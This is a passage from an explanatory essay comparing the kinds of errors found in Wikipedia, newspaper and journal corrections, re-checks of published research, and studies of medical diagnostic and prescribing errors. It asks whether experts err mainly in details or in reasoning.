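| Spatial | 1.2% |

About 42% of the numerical inconsistencies were off by one, often in years. The numerical, temporal, named-entity and spatial types, which nearly all concern details, make up 70% of the set. The true share of details is probably higher, because the "logical" type includes cases where two articles give different answers to a question with only one answer. If all the direct logical contradictions were of that kind, details would make up about 85%.

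Bayer notes in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* that the filter deliberately favored statements likely to be inconsistent, so the set doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole. He thinks the breakdown should still indicate roughly which types are most frequent. That inference is reasonable for contradictions but harder to defend for errors in general.

### What a search for contradictions misses

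This kind of search finds an error only if another article contradicts it, so it misses misconceptions repeated in every relevant article and wrong statements that appear only once. Contradictions are also clearer between numbers than between interpretations, because two accounts of why an empire fell might both be right, while two birth years for the same person can't be. Semnani and colleagues report that CLAIRE wrongly flagged legitimate differences between scholars. A careful annotator will reject these flags, but may sometimes also reject a real error of interpretation.

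Splitting articles into short statements can also hide errors in reasoning. If an article draws a bad conclusion from five true statements, a checker who examines each of the five separately will find nothing wrong. The conclusion is a statement too, but CLAIRE can catch it only if another article contradicts it.

Even a moderate difference in detection probability could produce the 70% figure. If wrong details and other errors were equally common in Wikipedia, and a method were 2.3 times as likely to find a wrong detail as any other error, 70% of the errors found would be wrong details. Methods can differ by much more than that, as the Dutch hospital's staff reports and chart reviews did.

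Semnani and colleagues also report that history articles had the highest rate of potential inconsistencies, at 17.7%, and mathematics articles the lowest, at 5.6%. These rates count flagged statements rather than confirmed inconsistencies, and nearly half the flags in the random sample were false alarms. The rates are also hard to reconcile with that sample, because nine of the ten subject categories have rates of at least 9.4%, yet CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the sample's 700 statements.

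If the contrast is real, perhaps the reason is that many articles mention the date of the same battle while few restate the same theorem, so a wrong date has more chances to be contradicted. The researchers suggest instead that precision is easier to maintain in subjects with more quantifiable information, but numbers were the most common source of contradiction in their data.

Some claims are unsound because they rely on retracted papers, even though they contain no contradiction and their citations give the correct title, authors and date. Bayer quotes the abstract of *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which identified 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers. Shi and colleagues considered 71.6% of the citations they analyzed problematic, either because editors had added them before the retraction or because the text didn't mention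 it. The problematic citations remained for a median of more than three and a half years.

### A language model as proofreader

A checker with access to outside sources can find errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in each day's "featured article" for a month. Featured articles have passed Wikipedia's most demanding review. Bayer investigated each claim and agreed that 28 of the 31 articles contained at least one error. He corrected 35 errors and rejected 13 of the model's other suggestions.

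Of the 35 corrected errors, 26 were details and 9 were concepts, by the rule used for the *Nature* comments. The details included a skyscraper listed with 70 floors instead of 67, a critic's misspelled name and an excavation credited to the wrong archaeologist. One of the conceptual errors was a claim that African striped weasels never eat reptiles or insects, which seems to have been generalized from captive animals that refused them. None of the 35 was purely an omission, but the model had been asked to find errors and may not have checked for omissions.

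It could also stop after finding the easiest errors. Several were mismatches between an article's text and the summary box beside it. Editors disagreed about one of the conceptual errors. An article on the British fourpence said that the coin and a threepence of the same diameter "could not co-exist". Bayer changed this because the two had circulated together for a decade. Another editor, Wehwalt, replied that the phrase meant only that the coins were incompatible, and that Bayer's new wording had introduced a mistake.

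| Audit | Who searched | Errors sorted | Share that were details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, first three subjects | Experts | 19 | 42% |
| Semnani and colleagues | LLM, then annotators | 331 | At least 70% |
| Bayer | LLM, then an editor | 35 | 74% |

The audits covered different subjects, which may partly explain why language models appeared to find errors of detail and experts other kinds of error. *Nature* tested only science, while many of Bayer's articles were about history, sport or entertainment. The archaeology comments suggest that a subject full of dates will produce many wrong dates, whether experts or models check it.

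These figures are also shares of the errors found, not error rates. None of the three audits counted how many details and how many other claims it examined, so their results cannot show whether exact details have a higher error rate than main claims.

Bayer's audit is more informative about causes, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. An article on a snooker tournament said that a player had needed "four snookers" to stay in a frame, apparently because an editor had misread "foul shots" and changed the wording a week before the article was featured. A confusing setting in a conversion tool had turned 5 miles into 10 kilometers, and the 70 floors were apparently the work of a vandal in 2020. A claim that Nizaa was the only Bantoid language with a certain grammatical feature was a mistake rather than a slip, since the source defined "Bantoid" differently from Wikipedia. These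 errors happened while people were copying, converting and rewording someone else's text, and none of them looks like an expert remembering the gist and forgetting the number.

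## Corrections in newspapers and journals, compared with independent checks

A newspaper or journal usually publishes a correction only after somebody notices the error, complains and persuades an editor that it is wrong, whereas anyone can fix a wrong date on Wikipedia without consulting the person who wrote it. Published corrections are largely of wrong names, dates and numbers, which fits the common belief. Surveys of people named in news stories and direct checks of published papers find many more errors, and a different mix of them.

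### What newspapers correct

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023.

| What was wrong | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, organization, place or similar | 57 | 24% |
| Character with the same sound as the right one | 23 | 10% |
| Date | 24 | 10% |
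| Other number or unit | 55 | 24% |
| Word with a similar or opposite meaning to the right one | 32 | 14% |
| Whole phrase | 30 | 13% |
| Other word | 9 | 4% |
| Grammar | 4 | 2% |

The wrong characters come from the way people type Japanese. A writer enters a word by its sound, the software offers several ways of writing it, and the writer picks the wrong one. This happened most often in people's names. Errors in names, characters, dates and other numbers account for 68% of the corrections. Another 26% were for errors that changed what a passage meant, which were the 62 wrong phrases and words of similar or opposite meaning.

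These categories are based on how much text the editors had to change, which is a poor guide to how serious an error was. One article gave a weight of two tons instead of 20,000. Another gave a figure per barrel instead of per gallon, and a barrel of oil holds 42 gallons. Either error could change an investor's decision. A third article had "sales" instead of "operating profit", which takes two words to fix but could badly mislead a reader about how a company was doing.

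None of the categories covers a bad inference or a missing fact. Iwamoto and colleagues built the categories from the corrections, so Nikkei probably published few corrections for either, though some may be among the 30 wrong phrases.

Iwamoto and colleagues also applied their categories to 620 wrong answers from collections of language-model errors. Wrong characters, wrong orders of magnitude and wrong units made up 21% of Nikkei's corrections, but only one of the 620 answers fell into any of these categories. The models tended to name a different prime minister, or give a different number with the same number of digits. More than half of the answers came from a collection of deliberately induced errors, so the contrast may not hold for ordinary use. If it does, a reader who is good at noticing absurd figures in human writing will get less help from that skill when checking a model. (Noticing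 errors was hard for a model too: GPT-5.4 did poorly at finding the ones Nikkei had corrected.)

The Independent's *If the New York Times is so inaccurate*, a reprint of a Washington Post analysis, lists 47 corrections to the New York Times's coverage of Donald Trump in the first five weeks of his presidency in 2017. It classes 15 as typographical, 27 as minor factual errors and 5 as significant. Even the significant errors each concerned a single fact. For example, the Times had attributed a parody account's tweets to Michael Flynn, the departing national security adviser, and had listed China as a member of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

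The list is weak evidence for the conclusion the analysis draws from it, that the paper's reporting was "broadly correct", though the conclusion may be true. An editor who will correct a middle initial is unlikely to publish a correction for giving a minor quarrel too much prominence, so the list would look much the same whether or not the paper's judgment was sound.

The Times's corrections to its COVID-19 coverage were less trivial. The paper made 576 corrections to 486 articles. Of these, 331 had nothing to do with the disease itself, and about half of those concerned spellings, locations or people's titles. The remaining 245 corrections concerned vaccines, case numbers, testing and similar matters. Reviewers judged that the original text had overstated the situation in 55% of these 245 cases and understated it in 24%. Numbers are central to a story about how fast a disease is spreading,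 so many of these errors probably involved details that were closer to decisive than peripheral.

The imbalance might mean that reporters expected the worst, or that readers who thought the paper alarmist complained more. Ten of the 346 reporters accounted for 24% of the corrections. This would fit the prediction that wrong beliefs produce clusters of errors, but those ten may have written more articles.

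The number of corrections a newspaper publishes also depends on how hard it looks for errors. Slate reported in 2007 that the Times had averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. The paper's public editor, Clark Hoyt, was alarmed that it had corrected 269 misspelled names by early August 2007, and called the misspellings a "cancer". Slate's columnist suspected that the paper was just hearing about more of its errors because it had begun inviting corrections by email and a toll-free phone number, which seems more likely than a ninefold increase in carelessness.

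### What people in the stories object to

In 1936 the journalism researcher Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 newspaper articles and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. Researchers have repeated his survey many times since. The largest version, by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, covered 3,287 stories from 14 American newspapers. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compared these with 504 stories from five Swiss newspapers. It also surveyed Italian sources, but only 15% replied, too few to show much. Respondents ticked the kinds of error they saw and rated the severity of each from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

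| Error according to the source | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalized | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
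| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Date wrong | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |

Names and dates, which fill the correction columns, are near the bottom of the list. Omissions are at the top, and Nikkei's log had no category for them. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because some of the misspellings were presumably in names.

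The percentages are per story, so they understate the difference in error rates between headlines and names. A story has one headline, so about 15% of American headlines were wrong, according to the sources. A story may have five or ten names, so if 3.4% of stories had a wrong name, the error rate per name was probably below 1%. Even if each source checked only their own name, the rate would be 3.4%, still far below the rate for headlines. A headline states a story's main claim, so this is the reverse of what we would expect from fuzzy-trace theory. But it isn't a fair test of the theory, because reporters work from notes rather than memory, and someone other than the reporter usually writes the headline.

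The severity ratings suggest that errors of detail matter to sources. In the American sample, factual errors and subjective ones (statements that are technically correct but misleading) both averaged 2.8. Swiss sources rated a wrong name the most severe error. But these sources had just seen their own names in print, and a reader who doesn't know them would hardly care. Sources' ratings of a story's credibility were more strongly correlated with the severity of its subjective errors (−0.62 in the American sample) than with that of its factual errors (−0.46).

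Maier also looked at how many factual errors the newspapers corrected, using 3,600 stories from ten papers. According to Slate, about 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The papers ran corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. Of the sources, 130 said they had asked for a correction, and four of them got one.

Slate's column describes most of the errors as minor, such as a wrong job title or a wrong age. In the larger American sample, a wrong age was the rarest factual error, reported in 1.4% of stories, and misquotation was the most common. People seem to think first of the kinds of errors that appear in correction columns.

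Maier's 1.9% covers only factual errors, so it doesn't show how often newspapers correct omissions or distortions. If newspapers correct those even less often than factual errors, their correction logs overstate the share of errors that are factual.

### Whether to believe the sources

The people who answer these surveys aren't neutral. A politician may call a quote distorted because it was embarrassing, and a company may call a story incomplete because it left out the company's good works. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested this by showing the complaints to the reporters. Sources had reviewed 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and alleged 200 errors, not counting headlines. The reporters disputed 78% of them. They admitted 46% of the alleged factual errors but only 5% of the alleged omissions, misquotations and distortions of emphasis. In about 60% of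 the 44 disagreements they explained, they said the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly.

Tillinghast replies that if the sources had been wrong, all groups of reporters should have disputed their claims about equally. But reporters over 35 admitted 40% of the alleged errors, and younger ones only 14%. Tillinghast infers that there were probably more errors than reporters would admit. The difference shows that reporters' attitudes affected their answers, but it doesn't show who was right. Admissions also didn't consistently rise with experience, since reporters who had worked for three or more newspapers admitted 16% of the alleged errors and those who had worked for one or two admitted 47%.

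Evidence that doesn't depend on either party would be better. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 1979 proposal to compare stories with official records, but note that most of what a story reports doesn't appear in any record. They also cite a 2009 Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54%, which is close to the rate sources report. This suggests that sources don't greatly exaggerate how common errors are, but it doesn't show whether a particular omission was unfair. Sources may also be too lenient, since an earlier American survey found them less critical of reporters they knew personally.

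In Tillinghast's study, factual errors made up 42% of the errors that sources alleged (84 of 200), but about 87% of those that reporters admitted (roughly 39 of 45). If the sources were right, the admitted errors greatly overstate the share that were factual, but if the reporters were right, the admitted errors give a fair picture and most of the other complaints were differences of opinion. Tillinghast leans toward the reporters' view for much of the disagreement, though each side is probably right about some complaints. Whether or not it is real, an alleged error of emphasis is very unlikely to reach a correction log if the reporter won't admit it.

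Sources and reporters also disagreed about what caused the errors. Sources in the American and Swiss surveys most often blamed the reporter's lack of understanding, which would produce mistakes rather than slips. The San Jose reporters attributed 68% of the errors they admitted partly to their own carelessness, which suggests slips. They may have found carelessness easier to admit than ignorance, or they may have admitted mainly the errors that really were slips.

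### What journals correct

*Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) examined 214 notices that three psychology journals published between 2010 and 2018. Of the 247 errors it identified, 46% concerned references, appearance or metadata, such as an author's affiliation. Another 17% concerned the hypotheses, methods, data or analysis. Most of the rest were errors in reporting, which can be trivial or serious.

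In 65 of the notices, the corrected results differed from the original ones, but in only three did the authors say that their main conclusion had changed. In 33 they said that it still held, and in 29 they didn't address the question. Heyman and Maerten compared 476 of the original and corrected results that mattered to the conclusions. They judged that 32% of the corrections weakened the original conclusion and 15% strengthened it, and they couldn't tell for the rest. A weaker result may still support the conclusion, so authors who stood by theirs weren't necessarily wrong, but three changed conclusions in 65 notices still seems low.

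The journals' own rules may be part of the explanation. *Frontiers in Psychology* gave authors a template with a sentence stating that the error did not change the article's scientific conclusions "in any way". Among notices for articles whose results had changed, 14 of 16 in that journal included a claim that the conclusions still held, compared with 3 of 19 in the *Journal of Affective Disorders*.

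*Psychological Science*, by contrast, generally refused to publish corrections of errors that didn't significantly affect an article's findings or a reader's understanding. Of its correction notices, 47% changed a result that mattered, compared with 13% in *Frontiers in Psychology*. The difference may be due to editors leaving out trivial errors, so the notices alone don't show that authors in *Psychological Science* made worse ones.

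Corrections in medical journals concern serious errors more often, though still in a minority of cases. Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, looked for errata (published corrections) to 127 articles that Canadian drug reviews had relied on. They found errata for 24 of the articles, describing 38 errors, and rated 12 as trivial, 20 as minor and 6 as major, meaning that the error affected the study's conclusions. One major error was an incorrect claim that a drug had produced a significant improvement at a certain dose. Another was a study length given as 158 weeks instead of 216, which a count by error type alone would group with harmless wrong dates.

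*Errata in Medical Publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) found 557 articles with errata in 20 medical journals over 18 months. Of these articles, 24% had at least one major error. This is a share of articles, so it isn't directly comparable with Farrah and Rabb's 16%, which uses a different unit. The average erratum listed 2.4 errors, so if no article had more than one major error, about 10% of the errors were major. The most influential journals published errata much more often. It seems likelier that more people read those journals closely than that their authors are more careless.

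A small slip can be as serious as a flawed analysis. In *Does haste make waste?* (2023), Chatterton, Ascher and colleagues reviewed 19 errata to studies of COVID-19 treatments and found one serious error, though they had expected the rush to publish to cause many. A missing "no" in the summary of the corrected study had reversed its finding on safety, so that it read "There was severe adverse event recorded in the study group" instead of "no severe adverse event".

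Anyone who read the whole article would have found the correct result, and the odd grammar might have made a careful reader suspicious. But a doctor skimming summaries could have decided against an effective treatment. The sentence contained no names or dates, so checking those wouldn't have caught the error.

### Checking published papers directly

All of these logs include an error only if someone noticed it and got a correction published. Researchers can avoid this limitation by choosing a sample of papers and re-checking them, although each method of re-checking still finds only the kinds of error it can test for.

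#### Whether the cited source supports the claim

Studies of medical articles distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelled author or a wrong page number, from quotation errors. A "quotation" here is any claim that cites a source, and it is wrong if the source doesn't support it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% had major errors, which seriously misrepresented the source. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In one major error, an author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

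Individual studies gave very different rates, and judging whether a quotation is accurate takes some interpretation, but the overall rate showed no improvement since the 1980s. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher rate of 25.4%, mostly because it counted quotations differently. Some studies report only the number of references they checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. The 2025 review estimates the number of quotations in such studies, and when it applied that method to the studies in the 2015 review, their rate fell to 17.0%.

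A quotation error is partly a wrong attribution and partly a failure of reasoning, because the author has often misread the source or claimed more than it shows. Such errors hardly ever appear in a corrections log. At the estimated rates, a medical article with 30 references would contain about 47 quotations, of which about eight would be wrong, including four that were seriously wrong. The three psychology journals published nearly 17,000 articles in the years that Heyman and Maerten studied, and the notices corrected 26 referencing errors of any kind. Even if psychologists misquote their sources a tenth as often as medical authors do, nearly all of their errors must have gone uncorrected.

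#### Whether the numbers agree with each other

Statcheck is a program that finds statistical tests in an article and recalculates each *p*-value from the other reported numbers. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, psychologists call a result significant if the value is below 0.05.) *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports that, in major psychology journals, the program found at least one *p*-value that didn't match the other numbers in about half of the articles with such tests. About 13% of these articles had a gross inconsistency, which may have affected the statistical conclusion. On average, 10.6% of the *p*-values in an article were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent.

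These error rates have a known denominator, so they are more useful than most of the figures from logs. The program also reports errors regardless of how embarrassing they are. Its results therefore support one part of the common belief fairly well, that for this type of detail, errors that might change a conclusion are several times rarer than errors in general. The results don't show whether a paper used the right test or drew the right conclusion from it, because Statcheck doesn't examine either.

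It can also count one misunderstanding many times. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles. The researchers had excluded another article because all 15 of its tests of one type were inconsistent, nine of them grossly. They suspected that the article gave the wrong degrees of freedom, a number used in the calculation. This looks like Jonathan King's confusion of casualties with deaths.

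#### Whether the analysis gives the same result

Other researchers have obtained the data behind published papers and repeated the analyses. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues started with 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 24%. The team assessed 145 papers and reproduced the results exactly for 53% and at least approximately for 72%.

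A failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove that the original was wrong. The researchers got at least approximately the same result for 88% of papers when they had both the data and the computer code, and for 38% when they had to reconstruct the data from its original source. Many of the failures may be due to vague descriptions of what the authors did, which are omissions rather than false statements. Authors who shared their data and code may also have been more careful.

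*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) also tests the authors' choices of analysis. Teams repeated the analyses of 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced 85% of the published results, but found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of the articles. The teams then changed the analyses in ways they considered reasonable, for example by leaving out extreme cases or measuring an outcome differently. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant and in the same direction.

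The comparison shows that many conclusions depend on analytical choices that Statcheck doesn't check. The other 28% isn't a rate of reasoning errors, though, because two competent economists can disagree about which cases to leave out, and an estimate can lose significance without changing much. The median effect in the new analyses was 99% as large as the original, and only three of the studies with significant results lost all of them. The sample probably makes the two fields look better than they are, since most journals don't enforce such strict rules on sharing.

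#### Whether the argument is sound

Language models have made it easier to look for errors in the reasoning as well. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The instructions were to ignore matters such as novelty, writing quality and experimental design. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper. Of these, 54% were in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures, and 5% in cross-references.

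The researchers examined 316 of the reported errors and confirmed 263, or 83%. They considered 86 of the confirmed errors (a third) substantive, meaning that the error could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. That share should be lower in a typical paper, because the errors they examined came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported something substantive. In the full sample, the checker reported at least one potentially substantive error in about 27% of papers.

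Some of these errors were very serious. In a paper on optimal control, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper contained a supposed proof of a theorem for which a human reviewer found a simple counterexample. Errors of detail could be substantive too. One paper described a data set of about 300,000 items as having 30 million. The mathematical category also includes typing errors in formulas, so its 54% isn't the share of errors that were in the reasoning.

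Bianchi and colleagues measured detection probability, which people who compile logs don't do, by planting 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The checker found 67% of the planted errors in mathematics, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in text and 54% in cross-references. Dividing each category's share by its detection probability gives a corrected mix of about 50% mathematics, 35% text, 9% tables and figures, and 6% cross-references. This is close to the original mix, so uneven detection probably doesn't explain why mathematical errors dominate. The correction assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, but the subtlest real errors may well be harder to find.

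Specialists wrote these AI papers in their own field, and other specialists had reviewed them. Even so, the belief that competent authors get the argument right and slip on details doesn't describe the papers well. Other kinds of writing will probably have a different mix of errors, since papers on AI contain much more mathematics than, for example, newspapers do.

### Rarer, or less often admitted

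Correction logs may contain few reasoning errors because experts make few of them, because few of them get corrected, or both. A checker can mostly trust the argument if such errors are rare, but if they are common and seldom corrected, a clean record is very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Tillinghast's survey is the most direct evidence that people admit such errors less often, but it covered only two newspapers in 1980. Delays in medical journals also suggest this. Farrah and Rabb found that errata for major errors appeared an average of 333 days after the article, compared with 175 days for other errata. Their sample included only six major errors, but two earlier studies also found that serious errors took more than twice as long to correct. Authors may have resisted the corrections, or the errors may have been harder to find and confirm. Either way, a larger share of serious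 errors than of other errors is probably still missing from the log.

Authors also leave harmless errors uncorrected. Heyman and Maerten describe a check of 35 psychology articles, 24 of which contained at least one number that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Only three of the 24 teams proposed a correction, and only one correction had appeared by 2020. The errors didn't seem to affect the articles' conclusions, so embarrassment about a wrong conclusion can't fully explain why so few were corrected. Many authors may simply think a small error isn't worth a notice. This weakens the argument from the logs, because an unknown number of errors in trivial details are missing from them too.

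The effort of checking probably matters more than embarrassment. Software can recalculate thousands of *p*-values, and anyone can look up how to spell a minister's name, but the teams that re-examined the economics and political science articles spent an average of 13 days on each. Teams with more experience found fewer of the results robust, which suggests that less experienced checkers missed problems. A newspaper reader or a busy journal editor can't do that kind of work, so flawed analyses would be scarce in correction logs even if every author were willing to admit mistakes.

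None of the direct checks gives an error rate for inferences that can be compared with the rate for details. Bianchi and colleagues counted bad steps in proofs but not good ones. The closest figure is the 8% of medical quotations that seriously misrepresent their source. That is lower than the 10.6% of psychology *p*-values that were inconsistent, but five times the 1.6% that were grossly inconsistent. These figures come from different fields and very different kinds of check, so they can't establish that reasoning is less reliable than arithmetic. But they do make it hard to argue from an expert's short list of corrected names and dates that the rest of the work is sound.

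## Studies of medical error

Medicine keeps much better track of failed reasoning than newspapers and journals do, because a wrong diagnosis often comes to light when the patient gets worse, while a bad argument in a history book can go unnoticed for decades. Medicine also depends on many names and numbers, and an error in a few of them can kill a patient. Studies of diagnosis mostly describe bad judgment, while studies of prescribing and giving medicines describe many more slips.

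### How diagnoses go wrong

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists, who treat adults with general medical conditions. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed the factors that contributed to each error. Cognitive factors, meaning faults in what a doctor perceived, knew or inferred, contributed to 74% of the cases. System factors, such as poor procedures or teamwork, contributed to 65%. Seven cases involved neither, so 46 must have involved both.

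The most common cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, which means processing the available information badly or failing to verify the conclusion. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. In one case, doctors blamed a patient's pain after a car crash on muscles and bones, and later found a ruptured spleen. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, but in one case a team didn't know about Fournier gangrene, a dangerous infection around the genitals. If this is the usual pattern, doctors who get a diagnosis wrong mostly have the facts they need but draw the wrong conclusion, which is nearly the opposite of what people commonly believe about experts.

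In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) put the eligible patients of five Swiss hospitals in random order and reviewed records until they had about 50 patients with a diagnostic error, rather than starting from known errors. They reviewed 347 patients, of whom 52 (15%) had at least one error. In 40 of the 52, doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late, and in 26 they had given too much weight to another diagnosis. Such errors can happen even when every name, date and number is correct. One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen, blistered leg. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient deteriorated overnight they suspected a blood clot in the lungs. The patient had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue under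 the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning.

In 40 of the 52 cases, doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis. This is partly just a description of a missed diagnosis, since there would usually have been no error to study if they had considered the correct one in time. Two other common failures are more informative about what went wrong: in 31 cases doctors didn't order a necessary test or ordered it late, and in 30 they didn't follow up an important finding from the physical examination.

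Reviewers also found it hard to agree on which cases were errors. Two internists judged every record independently and gave the same verdict on 86% of them, but mainly because 279 of the 347 patients clearly had no error. In the other 68 cases at least one reviewer saw an error or was unsure, and both saw an error in only 18. Discussions with senior colleagues turned 32 of the 48 disagreements into errors. Most of the errors in the final count are therefore cases on which two experienced doctors initially disagreed. (These figures add up to 50 errors rather than 52. The total would be right if the two cases that left both reviewers unsure became errors, but the paper says they became non-errors. It looks like a slip in a peripheral detail.)

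Researchers at 29 American academic hospitals took a random sample of 2,428 records of patients who had died or gone to intensive care. Two trained clinicians reviewed each record, and found that about 23% of the patients had had a missed or delayed diagnosis. The researchers estimated that problems in assessing patients accounted for about 21% of the errors, and problems in choosing and interpreting tests for about 20%. Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, warned in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study "does not tell us the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in the hospital".

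A survey of American doctors suggests that errors of judgment are more severe than other diagnostic failures. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked doctors to describe diagnostic errors they had made or seen, and analyzed 583. Errors of assessment, such as not considering a diagnosis or weighing it badly, made up 32% of the total. They made up 43% of the 162 major errors, in which a patient died, was permanently disabled or came close to dying, which implies about 28% of the less serious ones. But more than two-thirds of the errors were other people's, and doctors may be quicker to blame somebody's judgment when the patient has died. They may also remember disasters better than near misses.

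None of this research can show what share of all medical errors are mistakes in details. A diagnostic error is a wrong, missed or late conclusion, so these studies can count a mistake such as a misspelled name only if it contributed to one. The classification that Schiff and colleagues used includes mislabeled samples and test results that never reached the doctor, and testing failures of all kinds made up 44% of their cases. Many of those were still failures of judgment, since the largest group was tests that nobody had ordered in time.

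### Doctors' own explanations

Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, gave 24 doctors simulated patients with hormonal diseases and asked them to explain each diagnosis, so the researchers did not have to infer the doctors' reasoning from written records, as reviewers of old cases do. The doctors got 52 of 111 cases wrong, but the researchers had deliberately used the five hardest of ten trial cases, so the error rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The main causes were mistaking one disease for another (23%), missing the relevant context (21%), settling on a diagnosis too early, known as premature closure (17%), and lack of knowledge (15%).

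One doctor drew the wrong conclusion from a correct fact. The patient had a disorder of water balance caused by an antidepressant. The doctor wrote, correctly, that psychotropic drugs often cause this disorder, but then diagnosed gastroenteritis. The doctors' median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong.

Errors caused by lack of knowledge are harder to separate from errors in reasoning than the percentages suggest. In a case of high blood pressure caused by a hormone, one doctor diagnosed migraine without opening the laboratory results or scans, which the researchers called premature closure. Another looked at the laboratory results and still saw no hormonal cause, which they called lack of knowledge. But the first doctor might not have understood the results either. Frey and colleagues assigned each error to a single cause, while Graber and colleagues listed nearly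 six factors per case, and researchers still disagree about whether bias or lack of knowledge matters more. The conclusion that "faulty knowledge was uncommon" is therefore the least secure of the 2005 findings.

Lack of knowledge was more prominent in a study of treatment decisions. In *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis made by physicians*, Tausendfreund, Braun and Schmidmaier (2022) showed physicians and students a 20-minute video and gave them a booklet of key facts before they treated simulated patients. Faulty knowledge still caused 35% of the physicians' 223 errors, and misreading the patient's situation caused another 57%. For the students, the shares were 38% and 57%. Each case required 18 treatment decisions, and both groups made about 19 errors per 100 decisions.

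The physicians were 48 years old on average and worked in fields where osteoporosis is common, yet they did no better than students who had recently taken a course on it. This doesn't fit the prediction that mistakes become rarer with expertise, but the comparison is weak because the physicians completed only 64 cases in total and everyone had just watched the same video. Some of the errors classed as misreading also began with a detail, when participants overlooked that a patient was a woman or was elderly, or miscalculated a bone-density score, and so underestimated the risk of a fracture.

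### Findings missed and findings misread

In the survey by Schiff and colleagues, 11% of the errors, and 14% of the missed cancers, came from misreading a laboratory test or an image. A doctor can misread an image by not noticing an abnormality (a perceptual error) or by noticing it and misjudging what it means (an interpretive error). Errors similar to both types occurred in the simulated cases of Frey and colleagues. Several doctors overlooked a lung mass that was visible on a chest X-ray and was the key to the case. Another doctor diagnosed heart block, a fault in the heart's electrical signals, from a heart tracing that didn't show it.

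A specialist checking the written report may question an abnormality whose description doesn't fit the diagnosis. But if the doctor who wrote the report missed a mass, the specialist can find it only by going back to the X-ray.

### Prescribing and giving medicines

Researchers who study medication errors divide slips further. They reserve "slip" for doing the wrong thing and call forgetting to do something a "lapse". They also separate violations, in which somebody knowingly breaks a rule. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019) applied these categories to 108 errors that British junior doctors had described in interviews. Some errors fell into more than one category.

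| Type of error | High-risk medicines | Other medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in an unfamiliar situation | 10 | 17 |
| Mistake in applying a familiar rule | 14 | 26 |
| Slip | 5 | 14 |
| Lapse | 10 | 9 |
| Communication error | 5 | 2 |
| Violation | 0 | 6 |

Mistakes made up 57% of all errors, and slips and lapses 32%. The split was nearly the same (55% and 34%) for high-risk medicines, which include insulin, opioids and blood thinners.

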